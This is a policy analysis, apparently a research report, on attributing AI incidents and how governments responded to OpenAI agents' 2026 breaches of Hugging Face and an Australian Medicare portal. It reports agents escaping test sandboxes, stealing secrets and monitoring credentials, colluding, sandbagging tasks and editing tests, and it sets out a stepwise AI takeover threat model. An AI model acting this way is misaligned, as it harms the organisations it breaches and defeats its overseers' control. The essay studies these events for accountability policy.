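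Even an undisputed finding can be slow to produce a remedy. In January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, a US government body, blamed another, the FAA, for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport. Findings against its own government are a good reason to trust an investigator. According to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026), the chairman of the House transport committee had been waiting for the NTSB's report before deciding what to do. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 without waiting for the report, and the House approved a different one by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reported that the two chambers were still deadlocked in late July, eighteen months after the crash.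 They agreed about the cause but not about which aircraft should have to carry safety equipment.

An AI version of Annex 13 would also have to deal with evidence that may be held abroad. Investigators of an air crash usually find the flight recorders in the wreckage, so the lead country holds the best evidence from the start. After an AI disaster, the developer would hold much of the evidence, so the developer's country would have to contribute much more than a representative.

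### Expert reviews by the IAEA

The IAEA reviews nuclear plants and regulators when a government invites it. It sends a team of specialists from other countries, who compare what they find with the agency's safety standards and make recommendations they cannot enforce. The team's credibility comes from its members' expertise and the range of countries they come from, but the review depends on what the host chooses to show them. The agency's nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, had to revise its explanation of Chernobyl partly because the Soviet Union had supplied nearly all the evidence.

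A more recent review suggests that a government that distrusts the host can reject an international finding even when its own experts took part. In 2021, Japan asked the IAEA to review its plan to release treated water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific. The agency's task force included experts from China and South Korea. In July 2023, the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. China still banned all Japanese seafood imports when the release began that August.

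In September 2024, Japan agreed that China and other countries could take their own samples under the IAEA's supervision. Chinese laboratories found nothing abnormal, and in June 2025 China lifted the ban for most of Japan. China appears to have changed its policy because it could check for itself, though the samples may instead have given it a respectable way to end a ban it already wanted to end. China reportedly stopped the imports again in November 2025, during an unrelated quarrel with Japan over Taiwan. No evidence about the water could have protected the agreement from that dispute.

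### Syria and the chemical weapons investigators

In 2015, the UN Security Council set up an inquiry to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them. The inquiry blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government for others, including one with the nerve agent sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Within the space of a month, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the inquiry, and it closed.

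No country has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and it then created the Investigation and Identification Team. Unlike air accident investigators, this team is meant to name the perpetrator, though courts decide criminal guilt. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe".

Syria refused to let the team in. For its 2023 report on an attack in the town of Douma, the team drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, satellite images and models of how the gas spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. Russia and Syria continued to claim that the attack was staged.

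In April 2021, after the team's first reports, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any country. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran voted against. The findings were enough for a majority to act without Syria's allies, but they did not persuade those allies or lead the Security Council to act. Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

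The OPCW could suspend Syria without Russia's consent, but an agreement on advanced AI would need the support of the countries that build it, so a majority vote might not be enough. The case also shows why it is hard to judge an attribution by whether the accused side's technical experts accept it. Some Russian chemists may have found the team's evidence convincing, but they were hardly free to say so in public.

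### Investigations that companies agree to

AI has no international investigators comparable to any of these. The most detailed proposal for independent inquiries comes from METR, the non-profit that helped examine the Hugging Face intrusion. On 28 July 2026, the day before that examination began, METR (2026) outlined what outside researchers should ask after an AI agent acts against human intentions, and what access they would need.

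The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises two groups of questions for investigators. The first covers what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers why the agents were disposed to act that way. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

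To answer these questions, METR would want investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or recreate the environment in which the agents were working;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated tools, for example to learn how often similar behaviour had occurred during training.

Ideally, investigators would check how the model behaves when trained without a suspect part of the data. That would come closest to a but-for test of the developer's own choices, but repeating part of a large model's training could be very expensive.

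METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts. Air accident investigations work similarly, with a preliminary report due within 30 days. Two stages would suit governments that must choose a temporary measure quickly and a permanent one later.

A company would have to agree to all of this. OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood Research did not cover the training causes or the planned fixes, which make up most of METR's second group of questions. Companies also have legitimate reasons for caution, since anyone who can run an unreleased model might leak it or have it stolen. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

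### Proposals for legal powers

Critics of these voluntary arrangements want investigators to have the legal right to enter a company and publish what they find. Several American politicians have proposed something similar. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, to create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic experts. Markey argued that the public cannot rely on companies "with little incentive to disclose their failures".

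In November, the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the bill would create a review board inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board could open an investigation only after a majority vote, using published criteria. A third bill, whose text Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department.

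Neither Markey's board nor Luttrell's could assign legal liability, which follows the practice in aviation. The boards differ more in independence. A board inside CISA might have to judge CISA's own advice. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it in 1975 because it had to be free to criticise that department. A more recent example is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Department of Homeland Security panel without subpoena power. It published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

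Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as "near misses". Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the board might have had to treat the intrusion there as a near miss, even though the agents succeeded.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass will lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of an incident after it happens. The caucus could get information to Congress quickly, but it has no legal power to demand evidence.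 Congressional committees do, and Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the Democrats who will control the House in January plan to investigate AI companies. A partisan committee could make companies hand over documents that METR never saw, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust its interpretation of them.

Foreign governments might not trust an independent American board much more if they had no part in its work. Annex 13 works because a treaty gives other countries a right to take part. Congress would have to create such a right by statute, and its members might not want Chinese experts reading an American company's training records.

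### The US–China channel

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up what China's foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House gave a similar account but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Its next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

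The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The terms that the two governments have made public provide for warnings and conversation, but not for joint investigation, exchange of logs or access to the other country's developers. They also leave much of the warning system undecided. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly said who would staff the channel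 or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

A channel that carries only warnings would have been of limited use in July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so the American government would have had nothing to warn anyone about. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would probably have made contact first, to ask about the attack, and nobody in the American government would have known the answer. Two governments that wanted to compare credentials and server names, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, would need an agreed way to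 exchange such details quickly without exposing the rest of their networks.

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, said that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A warning could help, but the government receiving it would have to trust it.

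Friendly governments can also be told late. In the article on Markey's bill, Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and that OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister complained that the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox. The nuclear notification convention makes governments responsible for such warnings after a nuclear accident, but no equivalent exists for AI.

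### How laws define the causal link

Some companies are already legally required to report AI incidents, or soon will be. Investigators may first learn of an incident from one of these reports. The laws use different wording for how closely an AI system must be connected with the harm.

| Law | Who is responsible | Required link between AI and harm | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | The system "directly or indirectly" led to serious harm; a "reasonable likelihood" of a link is enough | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
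| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | Loss of control "causing" death or injury, or harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer of a frontier model | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, if someone sues | A court can presume the link | None | Products marketed from 9 December 2026 |

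The EU's definition of a serious incident has applied since February 2025. But the accompanying duty to report covers only providers of high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those systems. The rules will apply first to uses such as running critical infrastructure, and later to AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as machinery. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

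Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim seeking compensation must normally prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

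The invented blackout shows how much the wording matters. Suppose it happens in the European Union in February 2028. Three people die when their breathing machines stop, and businesses lose €2 billion in output, although little property is damaged. A Californian company trained the underlying model, and a European vendor built it into the forecasting agent. After a week, engineers think it 60% likely that the blackout would not have happened without the agent's commands.

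Under the EU AI Act, the vendor probably has to report within ten days of learning about the deaths. There is a 60% chance that the agent contributed to them indirectly, which surely counts as a reasonable likelihood. The two-day limit might not apply, because it covers only disruption that is both serious and "irreversible", and crews restored the power. The vendor's best argument is that the agent was never a high-risk system. In the electricity supply, that category covers safety components. The vendor sold the agent to forecast demand, and the grid company's worker gave it the ability to switch lines.

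California's SB 53 may not require the developer to report. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which does not include lost output. Three deaths would be enough if they resulted from "loss of control" of the model, but legislators did not define that phrase. The developer could argue that nobody lost control, since the agent used permissions a person had given it.

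New York's amended RAISE Act largely adopts California's definitions, so the same argument arises. But a developer that loses the argument has only 72 hours to report the incident after learning facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one has occurred, so it could not wait for the engineers to become more certain.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the families of the dead could sue the vendor, and perhaps the developer as the supplier of a defective component. The case would be exceptionally complex technically, and a judge might well accept 60% as "likely" and presume that the agent caused the deaths. The vendor could rebut this presumption by showing that the storm would have brought the grid down anyway. If someone had planted instructions for the agent to read, that person's part would not reduce what the vendor owed the families. The businesses would get nothing for their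 lost output, because the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage.

A European regulator would probably hear of the blackout within days, officials in California and New York might never receive a report, and a court might order the vendor to pay. All of this could happen before the evidence was strong enough for an accident investigator, who would need a probability above 66%. Other governments should be careful about treating the court's decision as an attribution, because a court can presume a causal link and rule against a vendor that fails to disprove it, even if no one has established what happened.

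Another weakness of the reporting laws is that the company is usually the first to judge whether its own product was involved, and it may miss a link if it never looks for one. The EU reduces this problem by setting a final reporting deadline that runs from when the company learns of the incident, even if it hasn't worked out the cause. It also bars providers from altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry until they have told the authorities. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would similarly make companies preserve forensic records, including the model itself, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

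American proposals for federal reporting also differ in what they would cover. Under Rep. Moran's bill, described in his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department to an impending disaster that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A federal judge would then decide whether to halt the model's release. The judge would need convincing evidence about the impending disaster, but no one would have to attribute a past harm to the model.

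Several of these definitions are a poor fit for the known incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so under SB 53 it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. Even then, the law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not cover the intrusion, which began inside a test and in which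 most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

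## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, though existing laws may not have required them to disclose it. Governments therefore could not excuse inaction by saying that nobody knew whose systems had done it. If a clear cause is usually enough to bring governments together, they should have agreed on something substantial by the end of the year. Soares, who thinks that even clear findings change little, would have expected no such agreement. Krueger thinks that leaders can act without a disaster, which implies that some would have started before the incidents became public. These incidents are less useful for testing the claim that governments act together *only* when the cause is clear, because the evidence against it would be a joint response to an event whose cause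 was unclear.

Dates and stated reasons help to separate responses to the incidents from plans that already existed.

| Response | When it began | Link with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI audit law | Signed 6 July | None, since it came before the Hugging Face attack |
| Australia's plans for AI laws | By 20 July | None at first, since the government did not yet know about the Medicare breach |
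| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Summer, probably before OpenAI's admission of 21 July | Took up the incidents later |
| Senate subcommittee inquiry | 9 September | Direct response to the reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| US–China warning channel | September | Uncertain, though it covers future incidents |
| Australia's review and planned regulator | 24 September and 10 November | Direct response to the Medicare breach |
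| White House accord | 29 September | Uncertain, since AI executives were also calling for a slowdown |

### American inquiries and a voluntary accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI's admission. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates its start to the summer, and Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a report that it had lasted months. All three accounts can be right if the inquiry began in June or the first three weeks of July. The FTC might still have been reacting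 to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July.

The incidents gave the FTC more to investigate. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The Senate inquiry is the best American example of a detailed finding leading to action. On 9 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Hawley was responding to OpenAI's account of the attack and wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October. He wrote 50 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but two weeks after OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its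 staff knew the agents were misbehaving. In July, nobody outside the company could have known that the staff knew this.

Hawley also used the gaps in the evidence, which can be an argument for delay, as a reason to investigate. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports his complaint that the outside investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack.

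Hawley had another reason besides the attack. His letter mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* reports that politicians also seemed to be reacting to the resignation that week of another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of putting competition before safety. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Congress received these warnings at the same time as the findings about what happened in July, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the response.

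State officials acted separately. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. Florida's attorney general acted before investigators had finished. The state's 28 September request for a temporary injunction cited a news report that AI companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of *potential* incidents.

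On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves. Trump had called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" earlier that month, and he described the accord as "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Walker notes that the accord's rules were similar to what the companies were already doing.

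Governments did less together than individually. In September, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The briefing did not commit anyone to anything, and the warning channel does not restrict how companies build or test AI.

### The Medicare breach

Australia had a direct grievance, and its response was more specific. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes what followed, based on documents the government gave to parliament in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system run by the agency Services Australia, and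 retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs.
- At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September, Services Australia's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
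- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another 9 to pass the report to its leaders. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach when they met.

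Attributing the Medicare breach took almost no investigation, because Australia learned of the intrusion and the intruder's identity from the same OpenAI email. This also made Australia more dependent on OpenAI than Hugging Face had been. Services Australia could test whether the weakness existed, but it had not noticed the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

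Kwon began his evidence by apologising. He said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify victims immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and that he supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI had found the breaches while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack. If its agents had not attacked a company that noticed them in July, Australia might still not know about the June breaches.

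The hearing was part of an inquiry that parliament had set up before it knew about the breach. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records that parliament appointed the committee on 20 August and that the government had published a list of planned AI reforms on 20 July. The list covered a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety, consumer protection and automated decisions by federal agencies. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for national AI laws.

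The government ordered a separate review because of the breach. The *Terms of Reference*, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) released on 24 September, says the review "follows reporting from OpenAI". Officials were to consider reporting duties, penalties and how agencies share information. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. Officials will also consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

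None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Still, nothing on the July list was aimed at AI agents that break into computers. The breach seems to have changed what Australia planned to legislate more than whether it would legislate.

### What the delay changed

The delay's most practical effect was on security. The portal apparently still had the weakness in mid-September, so other intruders could have used it for almost three months after OpenAI's agent did. The government has since ordered a stocktake of its systems, due by March 2027, to find any others AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

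Australians learned about the breach and who was responsible at the same time, so the delay did not give public alarm time to fade, as people fear a long disaster inquiry will. The delay made matters worse for OpenAI, because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could complain about the silence as well as the break-in. As after Chernobyl, late notice became a grievance in its own right, and its remedy, a duty to report quickly, did not depend on what had gone wrong.

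A prompt report might not have led to a prosecution either. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because its conduct was legal. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Clear attribution can make punishment harder under existing law, because it may establish that nobody intended the harm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive had said he did not believe OpenAI acted with malice.

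It is difficult to tell whether the public blamed the agent, OpenAI or the agency with the vulnerable portal for the Medicare breach. A JWS Research survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, with the rest conflicted or unsure. But the survey covered AI in general and took place before Australians had heard about the breach.

### What the companies did on their own

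OpenAI and Anthropic did more to slow their own work than the American government. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models, including part of their training, and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported. It began releasing Astra in September, but announced on 28 September that it would not release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in safety tests. Anthropic also paused some training, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

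A company can respond this quickly because it holds the evidence and needs nobody else's consent. It can also end a pause whenever it likes, and the pause does not bind its rivals.

Some officials distrusted the companies' motives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accused AI firms of frightening Americans into demanding regulation that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. That motive could explain why a leading company would ask for a licensing system, but it does not explain well why one would cancel a release, which loses the company sales and gives its competitors time. OpenAI's cancellation still does not prove that it was putting the public first, because a company might also cancel a model that customers would not trust.

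Trump refused to slow development, and rivalry with China gave him a reason. If the United States paused and China did not, the United States could lose its lead, no matter how certain everyone was about what had happened at Hugging Face.

### A clear cause and no known deaths

By early December, no treaty restricting advanced AI had followed these incidents. This is little evidence about whether a clear cause helps governments act, because the known harm was so limited that people on both sides of the argument should have expected no treaty. Nobody is known to have died, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

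Suppose, for illustration, that people who think clear attribution helps would have given a treaty a 10% chance after incidents like these, and people who think it makes no difference would have given it 2%. The absence of a treaty multiplies the odds in favour of the second view by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the second about 52%. A treaty would have been much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds in favour of the first view by five and raising it from 50% to about 83%.

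The contrast between Australia and the United States is more useful. Both governments had an admission from the same company, yet Australia planned binding rules while the White House accepted voluntary ones. The clarity of the cause cannot explain this difference. A likelier explanation is which companies the rules would burden. Australia was a victim and has no leading AI developer, so strict rules would fall mostly on foreign companies. The United States would be restricting companies that it wants to keep ahead of China's. However, the two countries differ in other ways, including Australia's existing plans to legislate, and Australia also hopes to attract investment from American AI companies.

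In 2026 governments knew which company was responsible, but the one new agreement between rival powers was still about warnings. This also complicates the inference that governments started with early warning after Chernobyl because they were unsure of the cause. They may find it easier to promise information than to accept restrictions. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that Albanese called for global safeguards after the breach, and the Australian review mentions work on common international standards for reporting incidents. If governments agree on those standards but nothing else, it will be hard to explain the lack of restrictions by uncertainty about who was responsible.

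Governments might still blame uncertainty about what went wrong. People who agreed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face disputed whether the attack was a new kind of danger or a familiar kind of negligence.

### Warning shot or security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, later described it as a major warning shot and possibly the last, speaking for herself and not for METR. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but she found hundreds working together, some of them willing to fail their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

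Cotra compared this with the "reward hacks" that researchers had reported about six months earlier, in which a single model earned a high score by cheating, for instance by editing the test. Measured against those, she felt that the July attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her argument has several steps:

1. Within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
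2. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models into the group.
3. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control over how it develops future models.
4. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models, which would put military power within the group's reach.

Only the first step has a date, around the end of February 2027, and Cotra was not predicting a takeover by then. The 50% figure is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The later steps depend on companies and governments continuing to trust systems that have already misbehaved.

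OpenAI's technical report gives some support to her first step. On 19 July, agents used a known flaw to break out into OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials of a security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. In a separate test that day, another model found a signing key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create new administrator credentials. These agents had the kind of access a hidden operation would need. OpenAI says they were trying to complete their tests, and there is no public evidence that they planned to stay.

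Other people saw the attack as a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had run dangerous tests on machines that could reach the internet and had let them continue after an alert in June. Some readers of Cotra's account asked why the company had not unplugged the machines. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) presented the attack to a conservative American audience as human error.

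Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" for a different reason. They think an inquiry into how the model behaved, rather than how managers designed and ran the test, could give the company a legal defence. The concern is reasonable, since even the Australian government's terms of reference describe a model "undertaking mis-aligned activity" without mentioning whoever gave it internet access and no safeguards. But OpenAI did not escape blame in either country. Hawley called the company reckless, and Australia's ministers proposed to make companies criminally responsible.

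The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Better isolation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the security failure does not explain why the agents looked for a way out. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A company could seal every test environment and still sell a model that behaves this way. The behavior also came from training OpenAI designed, so treating it as a new danger does not excuse the company.

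Some people treated the July attack as a warning shot, but others did not. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that Altman called it the most serious unexpected behaviour his company had seen. Senators from both parties demanded information. Two months later, Trump was still calling such dangers a hoax, although nobody disputed whose agents had carried out the attack.

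Future incidents may be harder to attribute. The July agents were not trying to fool human investigators. Cotra expects later agents to be better at hiding what they did and worries that companies could cover up what they find, so governments may not get such a clear account again.
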